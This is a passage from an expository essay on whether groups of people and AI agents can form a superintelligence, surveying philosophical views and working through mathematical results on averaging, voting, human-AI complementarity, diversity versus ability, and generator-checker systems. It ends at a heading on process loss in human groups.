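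Vinge also raised a difficulty for his own proposal. He called a human-like mind that only ran faster "weakly" superhuman, and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years. One can have the same doubt about a thousand dogs. Vinge expected a strongly superhuman intelligence to be a society of parts, but thought some of the parts would be very competent.

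A system qualifies as Bostrom's collective superintelligence, defined in the first section, if it performs well enough, whether or not the network wakes up. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, describes such a system as especially good at tasks that can be broken into parts and done in parallel.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to AI programs in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He suggested that advanced AI might consist of many services, each with a limited job, instead of one agent with its own long-term goals. One service might translate documents, another design circuits, and others develop new services as people needed them. The collection could handle almost any task, even though no single service was general.

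Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), proposing that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but each fall short of AGI. This reverses the order in the argument from retained advantages, in which an AGI comes first and its copies then form a group. For a group of lesser agents to be generally intelligent, their skills must together cover nearly every task, and something must assign each task to an agent that can do it. If only a very capable agent could assign the tasks, most of the generality would lie in that agent.

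Genewein and colleagues treat groups as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. In their example of a fully automated corporation, specialized AGIs divide up a problem too large for any one of them, and so avoid limits such as how much text one model can consider at once. The agents might instead trade in a market, where prices and auctions would direct their work without a central planner. Central planning might also work better for AGIs than it does for people, because the AGI head of a company could, in some sense, talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management.

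Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organizations mainly to members working in parallel and to specialists doing things together that a uniform group could not. Copies of a single AI model can clearly work in parallel, but it is an open question how far they can benefit from specialization, even if each copy starts with different instructions.

### Earlier leaps in intelligence

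Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the most ambitious version of the argument, based on history, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that every earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new kind of social unit, not from better individual brains. They expect the next one to come from a society of people and AI agents, and reject the idea of a single mind improving itself until it far surpasses us.

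Evans and colleagues' first example is primate intelligence, which grew with the size of social groups. Language then let people build on one another's knowledge. Writing, law and bureaucracy later created institutions that could coordinate work for longer than any member's lifetime. Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, and they write that the system "was functionally more intelligent than he was".

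They see large language models as the next step in this sequence, because the models learn from the writing of many people. Future arrangements might include one person directing many agents, one AI serving many people, or large groups of people and AIs whose membership keeps changing. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could set up a smaller group, which would disband when it finished.

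The history supports the modest conclusion that much of what people can do depends on institutions and inherited knowledge, but it gives weaker support to the prediction. The primate example even counts partly against the claim about individual brains. Robin Dunbar, an anthropologist whom Evans and colleagues cite, found that primates in larger groups tend to have a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Individual brains therefore seem to have changed along with the group.

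We also have a reason to expect AI to differ from the later examples. Once people had language, they could reorganize a society within a generation but could not make their brains ten times larger, so social change was the only fast way to become more capable. AI developers can both organize models into groups and train more capable models, and we can't tell from the history of writing or law which will contribute more.

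The contrast between one mind and a society may also be less sharp than Evans and colleagues suggest, since they hold that reasoning models already simulate a debate among several perspectives. If one model can simulate a group, the next intelligence explosion could come from a single very large model without contradicting their account. Their remaining claim is that developers should design systems by studying how groups divide work, disagree and check one another. That could be good advice whether or not a group ever outperforms the best single model.

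The economist E. Glen Weyl argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk described in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counted corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they have capabilities that individuals lack. Another of his examples is Kaizen, a system of continuous improvement in Japanese factories after the Second World War. Managers gave line workers selected information about the wider production process, and the workers became better at improving their own steps without anyone having to understand the entire process in detail.

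Kaizen is a good example of how a change in the flow of information can improve a group without replacing its members, but it does not show that the factory surpassed all human ability. In measuring intelligence, Weyl also puts less weight than most of the writers above on whether a system completes a task as a person would, and more on whether it monitors itself and responds to new information by its own internal logic. A system that does both well might still be mediocre at mathematics.

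### When a group is an agent

Bostrom argued in 1998 that companies are not superintelligences, partly because they are not intellects. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a possible answer in *Group Agency* (2011). In their account, an agent has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. A company may satisfy these conditions if it has procedures for settling what it believes and wants, and for acting accordingly. The passengers on a train do not satisfy them as a group, although each passenger is an agent.

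A group needs such procedures because simple voting can leave it with contradictory beliefs. Suppose a company's three directors agree to build a factory if and only if demand will grow and the company can afford a loan.

| Director | Will demand grow? | Can the company afford the loan? | Should it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
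| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The board could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the conditions, but it would then build the factory even though two of the three directors think it should not. List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group's judgment on a question need not match that of most of its members. A team of AI models that settled each step of an argument by vote would face the same problem.

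Whether a group is an agent tells us little about how intelligent it is. A board can be perfectly consistent and still make worse forecasts than its best director. Market prices might predict demand better than any trader, even if the market has no goals and is not an agent. So showing that a group is an agent may answer the objection that it is the wrong kind of thing to be superintelligent, but it doesn't show how well the group performs.

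Whether a group is conscious is also separate from whether it is intelligent. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the United States, taken as an entity with people among its parts, has many of the features that materialists usually associate with consciousness, such as processing a great deal of information, representing itself and responding to its surroundings. Some readers will accept the conclusion, and others will take its strangeness as a reason to doubt the materialist theories. Either way, a group's ability to solve problems does not settle whether it has experiences. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), deliberately leaves that question open.

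### Where the system ends

Anyone who calls the whole system intelligent has to decide what belongs to it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a mind can include objects outside the body. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, just as another character, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process that would count as cognitive if it happened in the head should also count when it happens outside it. They add that Otto always carries the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains, conditions that a library book he had never opened would not meet.

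The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins applied a related idea to groups in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). He studied how a US Navy crew worked out their ship's position near land. Some crew members measured the directions of landmarks, and others recorded the measurements and drew the corresponding lines on a chart. The lines met at the ship's position. Hutchins treated the crew and their instruments as one cognitive system because the calculation was spread across all of them.

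Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that this argument confuses being connected to a mind with being part of it. They call the mistake the "coupling-constitution fallacy" and mock it with a joke about a pencil that thought two plus two was four because it was coupled to a mathematician. By their reasoning, Otto's notebook can affect what he does without being part of his mind, just as the floor he walks on can.

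Robert Rupert, another philosopher, adds that human memory has properties that notebooks lack. For example, people often remember words better if they came up with the words themselves, and old associations can interfere with learning new ones. Rupert thinks psychologists can explain everything in Otto's case by saying that he has an ordinary mind and relies heavily on his surroundings.

Defenders reply that they do not claim the connection is enough by itself. The floor stores no information that guides Otto's decisions, while the notebook does the job that memory does for Inga. The main disagreement is about whether whatever does that job has to resemble human memory in detail. Requiring this would exclude the notebook, but it might also exclude an alien or a machine that remembered things differently from humans.

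This dispute matters less for measuring performance than it appears to, because both sides predict that Otto will find the museum with his notebook and fail without it. They disagree about whether to credit Otto's mind or Otto plus a tool. Erler and Müller describe the usual version of the second view, in which people get the right answer because a calculator does the mathematics for them, not because their own mathematical ability has improved. Erler and Müller's broader term, "intellectual augmentation", covers both better abilities and better results from tools.

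Where we draw the boundary of a mind affects which comparison is fair. If a person's everyday tools are part of that person's mind, a machine should have to outperform people with those tools. If an AI assistant is part of its user's mind, we have to separate them again to ask whether the two together do better than the assistant alone. An experimenter can avoid the philosophical question by testing the parts separately and together, and stating what each had access to.

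### Civilization as a superintelligence

If any group that can do more than its members is superintelligent, civilization already qualifies, and so did the first cities. Drawing the system's boundary that broadly would also make the prediction that people and AI will together form a superintelligence true but uninformative.

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet used the role of civilization to argue against a sudden growth in intelligence. He argued that an individual brain achieves little without the knowledge, tools and institutions around it, and that civilization as a whole, not any single person, creates new technology. Civilization has long been improving itself in this way, but Chollet thought its progress had been roughly steady because each advance makes the next one harder to achieve. Weyl shares much of this picture, as do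 Evans and colleagues, but they describe it more dramatically. Weyl says that superintelligence is already all around us, and Evans and colleagues say the same of the intelligence explosion.

The simplest reply is to use a higher standard, such as Bostrom's for collective superintelligence, which is measured against the early twenty-first century, or the one that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI. Human civilization in 2010 does not meet either standard, because its own groups are the ones a superintelligence must outperform. Under either standard, the prediction becomes a substantive claim that a future society of people and machines will far exceed today's best organizations in nearly every field.

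By this standard, history gives the argument some support. Humanity's collective intelligence has grown enormously since prehistory, though our brains have changed little, so another large increase is possible in principle. The Sumerian scribe's system is not evidence that such an increase is near, because all it outperformed was a single clerk, and a modern spreadsheet can outperform it.

A society that met the higher standard might not count as an ASI, because Genewein and colleagues define ASI as an artificial system. If people still did an essential part of the thinking, one could call the society superintelligent in Bostrom's collective sense, but its machines would not be an ASI on their own.

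### Corporations and better thoughts

Companies are the most familiar test case, since many are far more capable than any of their employees. In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to general audiences, describes a popular version of the argument. Some people call corporations existing superintelligences with the wrong aims, because they outperform individuals at a range of cognitive tasks and pursue goals, such as profit, that differ from humanity's.

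Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disputes the comparison. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that a corporation performs at a superhuman level on tasks that many people can work on at once, but at or below the level of a capable human on other tasks. A company can process a million insurance claims in a day, but it cannot produce an idea that is too difficult for every one of its employees. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* likewise accepts corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense, closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence.

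This is a strong objection to treating present companies as evidence. It also explains why companies compete for exceptional employees, which would make little sense if enough ordinary ones could do the job just as well.

But some of a company's limits come from its being made of people. Its best engineer can be in only one meeting at a time, and can pass on only a little of what she knows. A company of AGIs could copy its best engineer along with her memories, as the argument from retained advantages assumes. This would raise the group's average ability to that of its best member and reduce the losses from poor communication. Copying alone would not let the group think of anything its best member could not.

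Engelbart's account suggests where a system's extra ability could come from. He observed that people can take only small steps in understanding, but solve complex problems by arranging many of them. A task that can't be divided now may become divisible when someone finds a new method. Nobody can multiply two 50-digit numbers at a glance, but once people had a written method, anyone who knew the multiplication table could do it, and a group could share the work. Ilin's project divided a long proof into lemmas that separate programs could attempt and a kernel could check.

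So a group might reach results that no member could have reached alone, including some that once seemed to need a single brilliant mind, if somebody breaks the work into steps that the members can manage. But finding the right steps may itself take brilliance. Long multiplication is easy to carry out but took a civilization to develop, and a company whose employees cannot invent the next such method will not get it by hiring more people with the same limitation.

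## Mathematical results on when a combination beats its best member

In some cases, arithmetic is enough to work out when a group outperforms its best member. The answer depends on how the group combines its members' answers and how much the members' errors have in common. The simplest case is when all the members estimate the same number.

### Averaging estimates

Suppose three people guess that a 100-kilogram crate weighs 98, 110 and 116 kilograms. Their mean guess is 108. Their squared errors are 4, 100 and 256, which average 120, but the squared error of the mean is 64. The difference, 56, equals the average squared distance between the guesses and their mean.

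The same relationship holds for any set of guesses. Let *t* be the true value, *x* one member's guess and *m* the mean of all the guesses. Each member's error is

*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*),

and its square is

(*x* − *t*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)².

When we average this over all the members, the middle term disappears, because the guesses above the mean cancel out those below it. Rearranging the rest gives

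(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x* − *t*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)².

The crowd's squared error therefore equals the average member's squared error minus the spread of the guesses. Since the spread cannot be negative, the crowd is never worse than its average member, and it is better whenever any two members disagree. By this measure, averaging guarantees weak synergy but not strong synergy, since the person who guessed 98 had a squared error of 4 and the crowd's was 64. The crowd does best when its members err in opposite directions, as with guesses of 98, 90 and 112, which have a mean of 100.

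The social scientist Scott Page has used this identity, which he calls the "Diversity Prediction Theorem", to argue for diverse groups. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, accuses him of a basic mathematical error in this argument. More spread does not always make the crowd more accurate, because a change that increases the spread may increase the members' errors even more. If the person who guessed 116 had guessed 140 instead, the spread would rise from 56 to 312 and the crowd's squared error from 64 to 256.

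### Weights and shared errors

A group can do better than a simple average if it knows how reliable its members are. Suppose two forecasters are right on average, but their errors have variances (average squared errors) of 1 and 4. If their errors are independent, the mean of their forecasts has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the better forecaster's variance of 1.

The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so the better forecaster gets 80% and the other gets 20%. The combination then has a variance of 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than either forecaster's. The gain shrinks quickly as the second forecaster gets worse. With a standard error of 10 instead of 2, the second forecaster would reduce the variance by only about 1%.

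Errors are often correlated, for instance because both forecasters rely on the same data. If their standard errors are *s*₁ and *s*₂ and the correlation is *r*, the best weight for the first forecaster is

(*s*₂² − *r s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂),

and the lowest possible variance is

*s*₁²*s*₂²(1 − *r*²) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂).

| Correlation of errors | Variance with equal weights | Best weight for the better forecaster | Variance with the best weights |
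|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.05 | 133% | 0.8 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the best combination ignores the worse forecaster and so gains nothing. This happens whenever the correlation equals the smaller standard error divided by the larger one. Above that point a gain is possible again, but only by giving the worse forecaster a negative weight, which subtracts error that the two forecasters share. This is risky in practice because it requires a good estimate of the correlation.

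Correlation also limits what a large group can achieve. If the errors of *n* forecasters each have a variance of 1 and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the error of their average forecast has a variance of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. With a correlation of 0.5, this variance stays above 0.5 however large the group is, while two forecasters with independent errors would reach 0.5. If the errors of a million copies of one AI model were that correlated, their average estimate of a number might be no better than that of two equally good models with independent errors.

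### Majority votes

Many questions have answers that can't be averaged, but a group can still vote on them. Suppose three people vote on yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This is strong synergy, because even the best member is right only 70% of the time.

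Now suppose one voter is right 90% of the time and the others 60%. Their average accuracy is still 70%, and the majority does slightly better than before, at 79.2%. But the group would be right 90% of the time if it adopted the expert's answers.

If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate rule weights each independent vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's accuracy. In natural logarithms, the expert's weight is about 2.20 and each of the others' is about 0.41. The others' combined weight is less than the expert's, so the optimal vote always matches the expert's and has the same 90% accuracy. Overruling the expert would take six such voters, all in agreement, and a group of the expert and those six would be only about 90.1% accurate.

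In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved a well-known theorem about majority voting. In its standard form, an odd number of voters choose independently between two options, and each has the same probability, above 50%, of being right. With three or more voters, the majority is then more accurate than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

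Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, cites a 1992 proof by Ladha that positive correlation between voters weakens the theorem. For example, suppose that on half of all questions the voters all rely on one source that is right 70% of the time, and on the rest each voter is independently right 70% of the time. The majority then cannot be right more than 85% of the time, however many vote.

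If their errors are not assumed to be independent, three voters with 70% accuracy could do far better or worse than 78.4%. On 100 questions, they make 90 mistakes in total. If no two of them err on the same question, the majority is always right. If the mistakes always come in pairs, the majority is wrong on 45 questions, so its accuracy is 55%, compared with 70% for each member. Knowing each member's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict whether a vote will help.

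### Choosing whom to trust

A group could decide which member to believe on each question instead of voting. Suppose two AI models have accuracies of 90% and 70%, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong on 3% of questions, so the highest accuracy the group could reach by choosing between them is 97%, called the oracle bound. To reach it, the group would have to pick the right model every time exactly one of them was right.

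Exactly one of the two models is right on 34% of questions, the stronger on 27% and the weaker on 7%. Always trusting the stronger model is therefore right in about 79% of these cases, and a selector has to do better than that to improve on the stronger model. If it chooses correctly in 90% of these cases, the pair's accuracy is 93.6%. If it chooses at random, accuracy falls to 80%, the average of the two models' accuracies.

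*When Agents Disagree* defines the "crossover threshold" as the selection quality at which diversity starts to help a team. The threshold is high when one member is much better than the others, because the selector must then recognize the rare cases where that member is wrong. With a weaker selector, even a team with a high oracle bound may do worse than its best member.

### When a person and a machine make a good pair

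People and machines may make different mistakes, which should make them useful partners. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) derived a condition under which a person and a neural network classify images better as a pair than two people or two networks do. A statistical model combined the labels and confidence ratings of each pair. This comparison differs from strong synergy because the mixed pair has to beat other pairs as well as its own better member.

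Let *h* and *m* be the signal strengths of the person and the machine, meaning how clearly the correct label stands out from the noise in their judgments. If the noise is equal and *r* is the correlation between them, the squared strength of the mixed pair is

(*h*² + *m*² − 2*r hm*) / (1 − *r*²).

Two people whose judgments correlate at *r*ₕ have a squared strength of 2*h*²/(1 + *r*ₕ), and the formula for two machines is analogous. The mixed pair is more accurate than either other pair if and only if it has the greatest strength. The mixed-pair formula is the reciprocal of the lowest variance for two forecasters, with signal strengths in place of 1/*s*₁ and 1/*s*₂.

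Steyvers and colleagues estimated the correlations from 4,800 distorted images that both people and networks classified. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, and about 0.7 between two people or two networks. For their theoretical predictions, they used 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for people and 0.71 for networks. With those values, the mixed pair is best only if the machine's signal is between about 0.79 and 1.39 times as strong as the person's. If the person and the machine were uncorrelated, the range would widen to about 0.48 to 2.43.

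The formula gives a more favorable result when we compare the mixed pair with its own better member. If that is the person, the pair's squared strength exceeds *h*² by (*m* − *rh*)²/(1 − *r*²). The pair gains something unless *m* equals *rh*, although the gain may be tiny. But combining the signals this way requires knowing how strong each one is and how they are correlated. Steyvers and colleagues could estimate this from images whose correct labels they knew.

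A person who only sees a machine's advice has no such model. That may help explain why people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone in a meta-analysis described in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026).

### Different strengths on different cases

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) studied a person who takes advice from an algorithm and relies on it more for some types of case than for others. In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On their own, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average, and the algorithm is off by 0.5. Patients are of two equally common types, and the doctors weight their own judgment at 25% for type 1 and 75% for type 2.

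| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Similar strengths* | | | |
| Type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| *Very different strengths* | | | |
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctors use the algorithm equally sensibly in both situations, but they beat it only when its strengths differ enough from their own. If they reverse their weights, they can do worse than either they or the algorithm would alone. Their average error would be 0.79 if the algorithm's strengths were similar to theirs and they used weights of 90% on type 1 and 10% on type 2.

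Donahue and colleagues proved that the combination cannot beat both members in any of three situations: if each member's error is the same on every type of case, if one member is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the person gives the algorithm the same weight on every type. They also found the exact condition for a gain when the algorithm is better on average. Let *w* be the weight on the person's judgment, and let *d* be how far the algorithm's error is above its own average minus how far the person's error is above theirs. The combination beats both members if and only if

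(person's average error − algorithm's average error) × average of *w* < covariance of *w* and *d*.

The right side is large if the person takes over where the algorithm is unusually weak. When their strengths are similar, the right side is 0.1 and the left side is 0.125, so the doctors fall just short. When their strengths are very different, the right side rises to 0.175, and the doctors beat the algorithm by 0.05. This can happen even if both find the same type of case harder, as long as one struggles with it much more than the other.

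These proofs assume that, on each type of case, the combined error lies between the two members' errors. This is reasonable if the person picks one of the two answers each time, but it excludes gains from errors that cancel out. If the two forecasters had standard errors of 1 and 2 on every type of case, the first would always be better, but weighted averaging would still reduce the variance from 1 to 0.8. The assumption may also fail when people and machines exchange reasons. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team may settle on an answer that neither member had proposed.

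A combination that does better on average can still do worse on some cases. In the successful example above, the doctors' error on type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when they use the algorithm. Donahue and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, any combination that beats both members on average does no better than the unaided person on at least one type of case.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to larger groups. It repeats the warning that pairing a person with a program is not by itself a reason to expect a gain. The gain must have a specific source, such as different information or different models of the world.

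### No guaranteed gains

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that having a group's members report how confident they are is not enough to avoid these problems. Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions and a fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a single answer. It assumes the members are calibrated, meaning that when they give a probability of 70%, the answer is yes 70% of the time. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate member, whatever the questions are. They proved that every reliable rule always follows the same member, except possibly when another member is completely certain.

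Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and trusting the most confident member are therefore all unreliable. The three voters whose majority was right only 55% of the time show how this can happen. If each always reports 70% confidence, and their mistakes are split evenly between questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no, all three are perfectly calibrated, but you can't tell from their reports that their mistakes come in pairs.

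The proof constructs such a failure for any rule that does not always follow one member. Such a rule must disagree with each member on some combination of reports. For each member, the proof builds an example in which the member is right and the rule is wrong in those cases, and adds other cases to keep everyone calibrated. Together, these examples form a set of questions on which the rule does worse than every member.

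Certainty is an exception because a calibrated member who reports 100% is always right. A report of 95% is not enough, because the 5% of cases where the member is wrong may be exactly those where another member disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest one safe arrangement, in which either the person or the algorithm makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

The theorem shows that no rule using only calibrated probabilities can guarantee even a much weaker result than beating the best member. It does not show that combinations rarely beat their best member, and it does not cover members who explain their reasoning. Condorcet's theorem avoids the problem by assuming independence. A group can also learn from records of past cases which member to trust when they disagree, as Steyvers and colleagues' model did.

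### Evidence counted twice

Newer theorems account for how people actually use advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the benefit of AI advice as the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. A perfectly rational person can always ignore useless advice, so the penalty is zero and advice never hurts on average.

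Two sources may be useful together even when neither is useful alone. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and treatment makes sense only if the probability of disease is above 50%. A doctor's examination and an AI's analysis can each multiply the odds of disease by up to 20. Either one alone can raise the probability only to about 17%, which does not change the decision. If the two results are independent and both positive, they can raise it to about 80%.

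The penalty arises if people treat shared evidence as independent. Suppose a patient is initially as likely as not to have a disease, a blood test favors it by 3 to 1, and a doctor's examination counts against it by 5 to 1. The odds of disease are then 3 to 5, a probability of 37.5%. If an AI that has seen only the same blood test also reports odds of 3 to 1, the doctor learns nothing new. But a doctor who counts the test twice will get odds of 9 to 5, or 64%, and wrongly conclude that the disease is more likely than not.

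Amin and colleagues found three patterns, depending on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, the person and AI do best together until the AI is capable enough to do better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, a more capable one is a useful partner, and a still more capable one does best deciding alone. With high overlap, the partnership is never the best option, because a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and a more capable one does better alone.

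In all three patterns, the AI alone eventually does better than the partnership if it keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This result assumes that people make a particular mistake. If the doctor had information that the AI lacked and combined it correctly with the AI's, the partnership would still do at least as well as the AI.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how human and AI errors must be correlated for their combination to beat both members. Current models did not naturally meet these conditions on several sets of real forecasting questions. Prompts designed to make the models err in the opposite direction from people had little effect, and the paper suggests that developers may have to address the problem earlier in training.

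### Whether diversity beats ability

In the results above, every member answers the same question. A group can also pass a partial solution from one member to the next. Lu Hong and Scott Page studied this process in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their theorem is often summarized as "diversity trumps ability".

In Hong and Page's model, each possible solution to a problem has a value, and exactly one solution is best. A problem solver starts from some solution and either finds a better one or stays put. The members of a group take turns, each continuing from where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the solution. Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution alone, that every other solution can be improved by at least one solver in the population, and that a single solver has the highest average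 score.

The theorem compares two teams of equal size. One consists of solvers chosen at random from the population, and the other of the best solvers in a larger random sample. With probability one, there are team and sample sizes for which the random team does better.

Romaniega gives a small example that meets these conditions. It has four solutions, and each solver's column shows where that solver stops from each starting point.

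| Start | Value | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.25 | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | 0.50 | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 0.75 | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* | 1.00 | *d* | *d* | *d* |

Solver A has the highest average score, 0.75, while B and C each average about 0.69. None of them can get from *a* to *d* alone, but A can move to *b*, then B to *c*, then A to *d*, so the group exceeds the oracle bound. Adding a member helps when it can make progress where the others get stuck. Solver C also differs from A but never finds an improvement that A would miss, so adding C to A would achieve nothing.

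The mathematician Abigail Thompson found in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs the added assumption that no two solutions have the same value. She argued that the corrected theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. The random team is large enough to include every kind of solver, so it always succeeds. The "best" team consists of identical copies of the best solver, which under the model's assumptions do no better than one copy.

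Thompson illustrated this with six solvers and a die. Fifty rolls will probably select each solver at least once. After 10,000 rolls, the best fifty solvers drawn will almost certainly be fifty copies of the same one. Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, because an employer cannot choose fifty people from six applicants. The objection is weaker for AI programs, which people can copy, but copies of a language model may give different answers and so do not fit the theorem's assumptions exactly.

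Hong and Page also ran a simulation that does not need huge teams. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), with 2,000 solutions arranged in a ring, each with a random value from 1 to 100. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12 and moved whenever a step led to a better solution. A team of nine random solvers reached an average value of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best solvers, and did better in 97.6% of 1,000 trials. The best solvers tended to use the same few step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

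Thompson attributed the random team's success to randomness because teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than a typical random team in her simulations. In a reply, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Daniel Singer defends the original explanation and argues that researchers need a better measure of diversity. Grim and colleagues also report that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones. In another reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn calls Thompson's criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but credits her with drawing attention to the role of randomization.

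The replies uphold the theorem but not the broad advice people draw from it. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) accept the proof but consider the theorem a weak result about what can happen in very large groups. They also found that in nearly half their simulations the random team had all 12 step lengths, so it could search almost exhaustively.

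Grim and colleagues point out that the best solvers on a random ring are lucky, because their success does not carry over to other rings. When nearby solutions had similar values, some solvers did well on many rings, and teams of these experts usually beat diverse teams. Reijula and Kuorikoski gave the problem a different kind of structure and found that ability mattered more for small teams and simple problems, while diversity had a slight advantage for larger teams and more complex problems.

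### Dividing the work and checking it

In Hong and Page's model, every member can try the whole problem. Reijula and Kuorikoski distinguish this from the division of labor, in which a group splits a problem into parts and gives each part to a suitable member. Results about averaging and voting do not apply to the division of labor, because the members answer different questions.

Suppose a job has two parts, and both must be right. One program succeeds at design 95% of the time and at testing 50% of the time, while another has the reverse rates. If the parts are independent, either program completes the whole job 47.5% of the time. If each does the part it is good at, they succeed about 90% of the time. Picking the better of two complete attempts would succeed at most about 72% of the time if the attempts were independent, so dividing the work exceeds this oracle bound.

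Dividing a job into steps also creates more places for errors. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 36% of the time. If a perfect checker examined each step and allowed up to three independent attempts at it, the job's success rate would rise to more than 99%.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Multiplying 97 by 103 to get 9,991 is easy, but finding those factors from 9,991 takes longer. A generator that proposes answers and a checker that rejects wrong ones can therefore do together what neither can do alone. For example, a language model can write a proof, and a proof assistant's kernel can check it even though the kernel cannot find proofs itself. Hong and Page's model also assumes perfect checking, since every solver can tell whether a new solution is better than the old one.

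An imperfect checker limits the result. Suppose the generator's attempts are independent and each is right with probability *p*. The checker accepts every right answer and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer it accepts. That answer is right with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Generator's success rate | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
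|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

More attempts raise the chance that the system accepts an answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right. On hard problems, where right answers are rare, the checker has to be extremely strict. If a generator succeeds 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

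Correlated errors also limit the value of checking. A model that checks its own work may accept a wrong answer for the same reason it proposed it. A second checker helps only if it rejects some of the wrong answers that the first one accepts. If two checkers each accept 10% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong answers will pass both, but 10% will still pass if the checkers make the same errors.

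The best way to organize a group may also depend on the problem. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compares groups that select the best of several independent solutions with chains in which each person improves on the previous person's solution. In simulations and experiments, the better method depended on the complexity of the problem and on an aspect of the members' skill. A bad start may leave later members of a chain stuck.

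## Experiments on human groups

The theorems in the last section apply to fixed rules for combining answers. People working on a problem together have to settle on a method as they talk, and psychologists have measured how much groups gain or lose by working this way.

### Process loss

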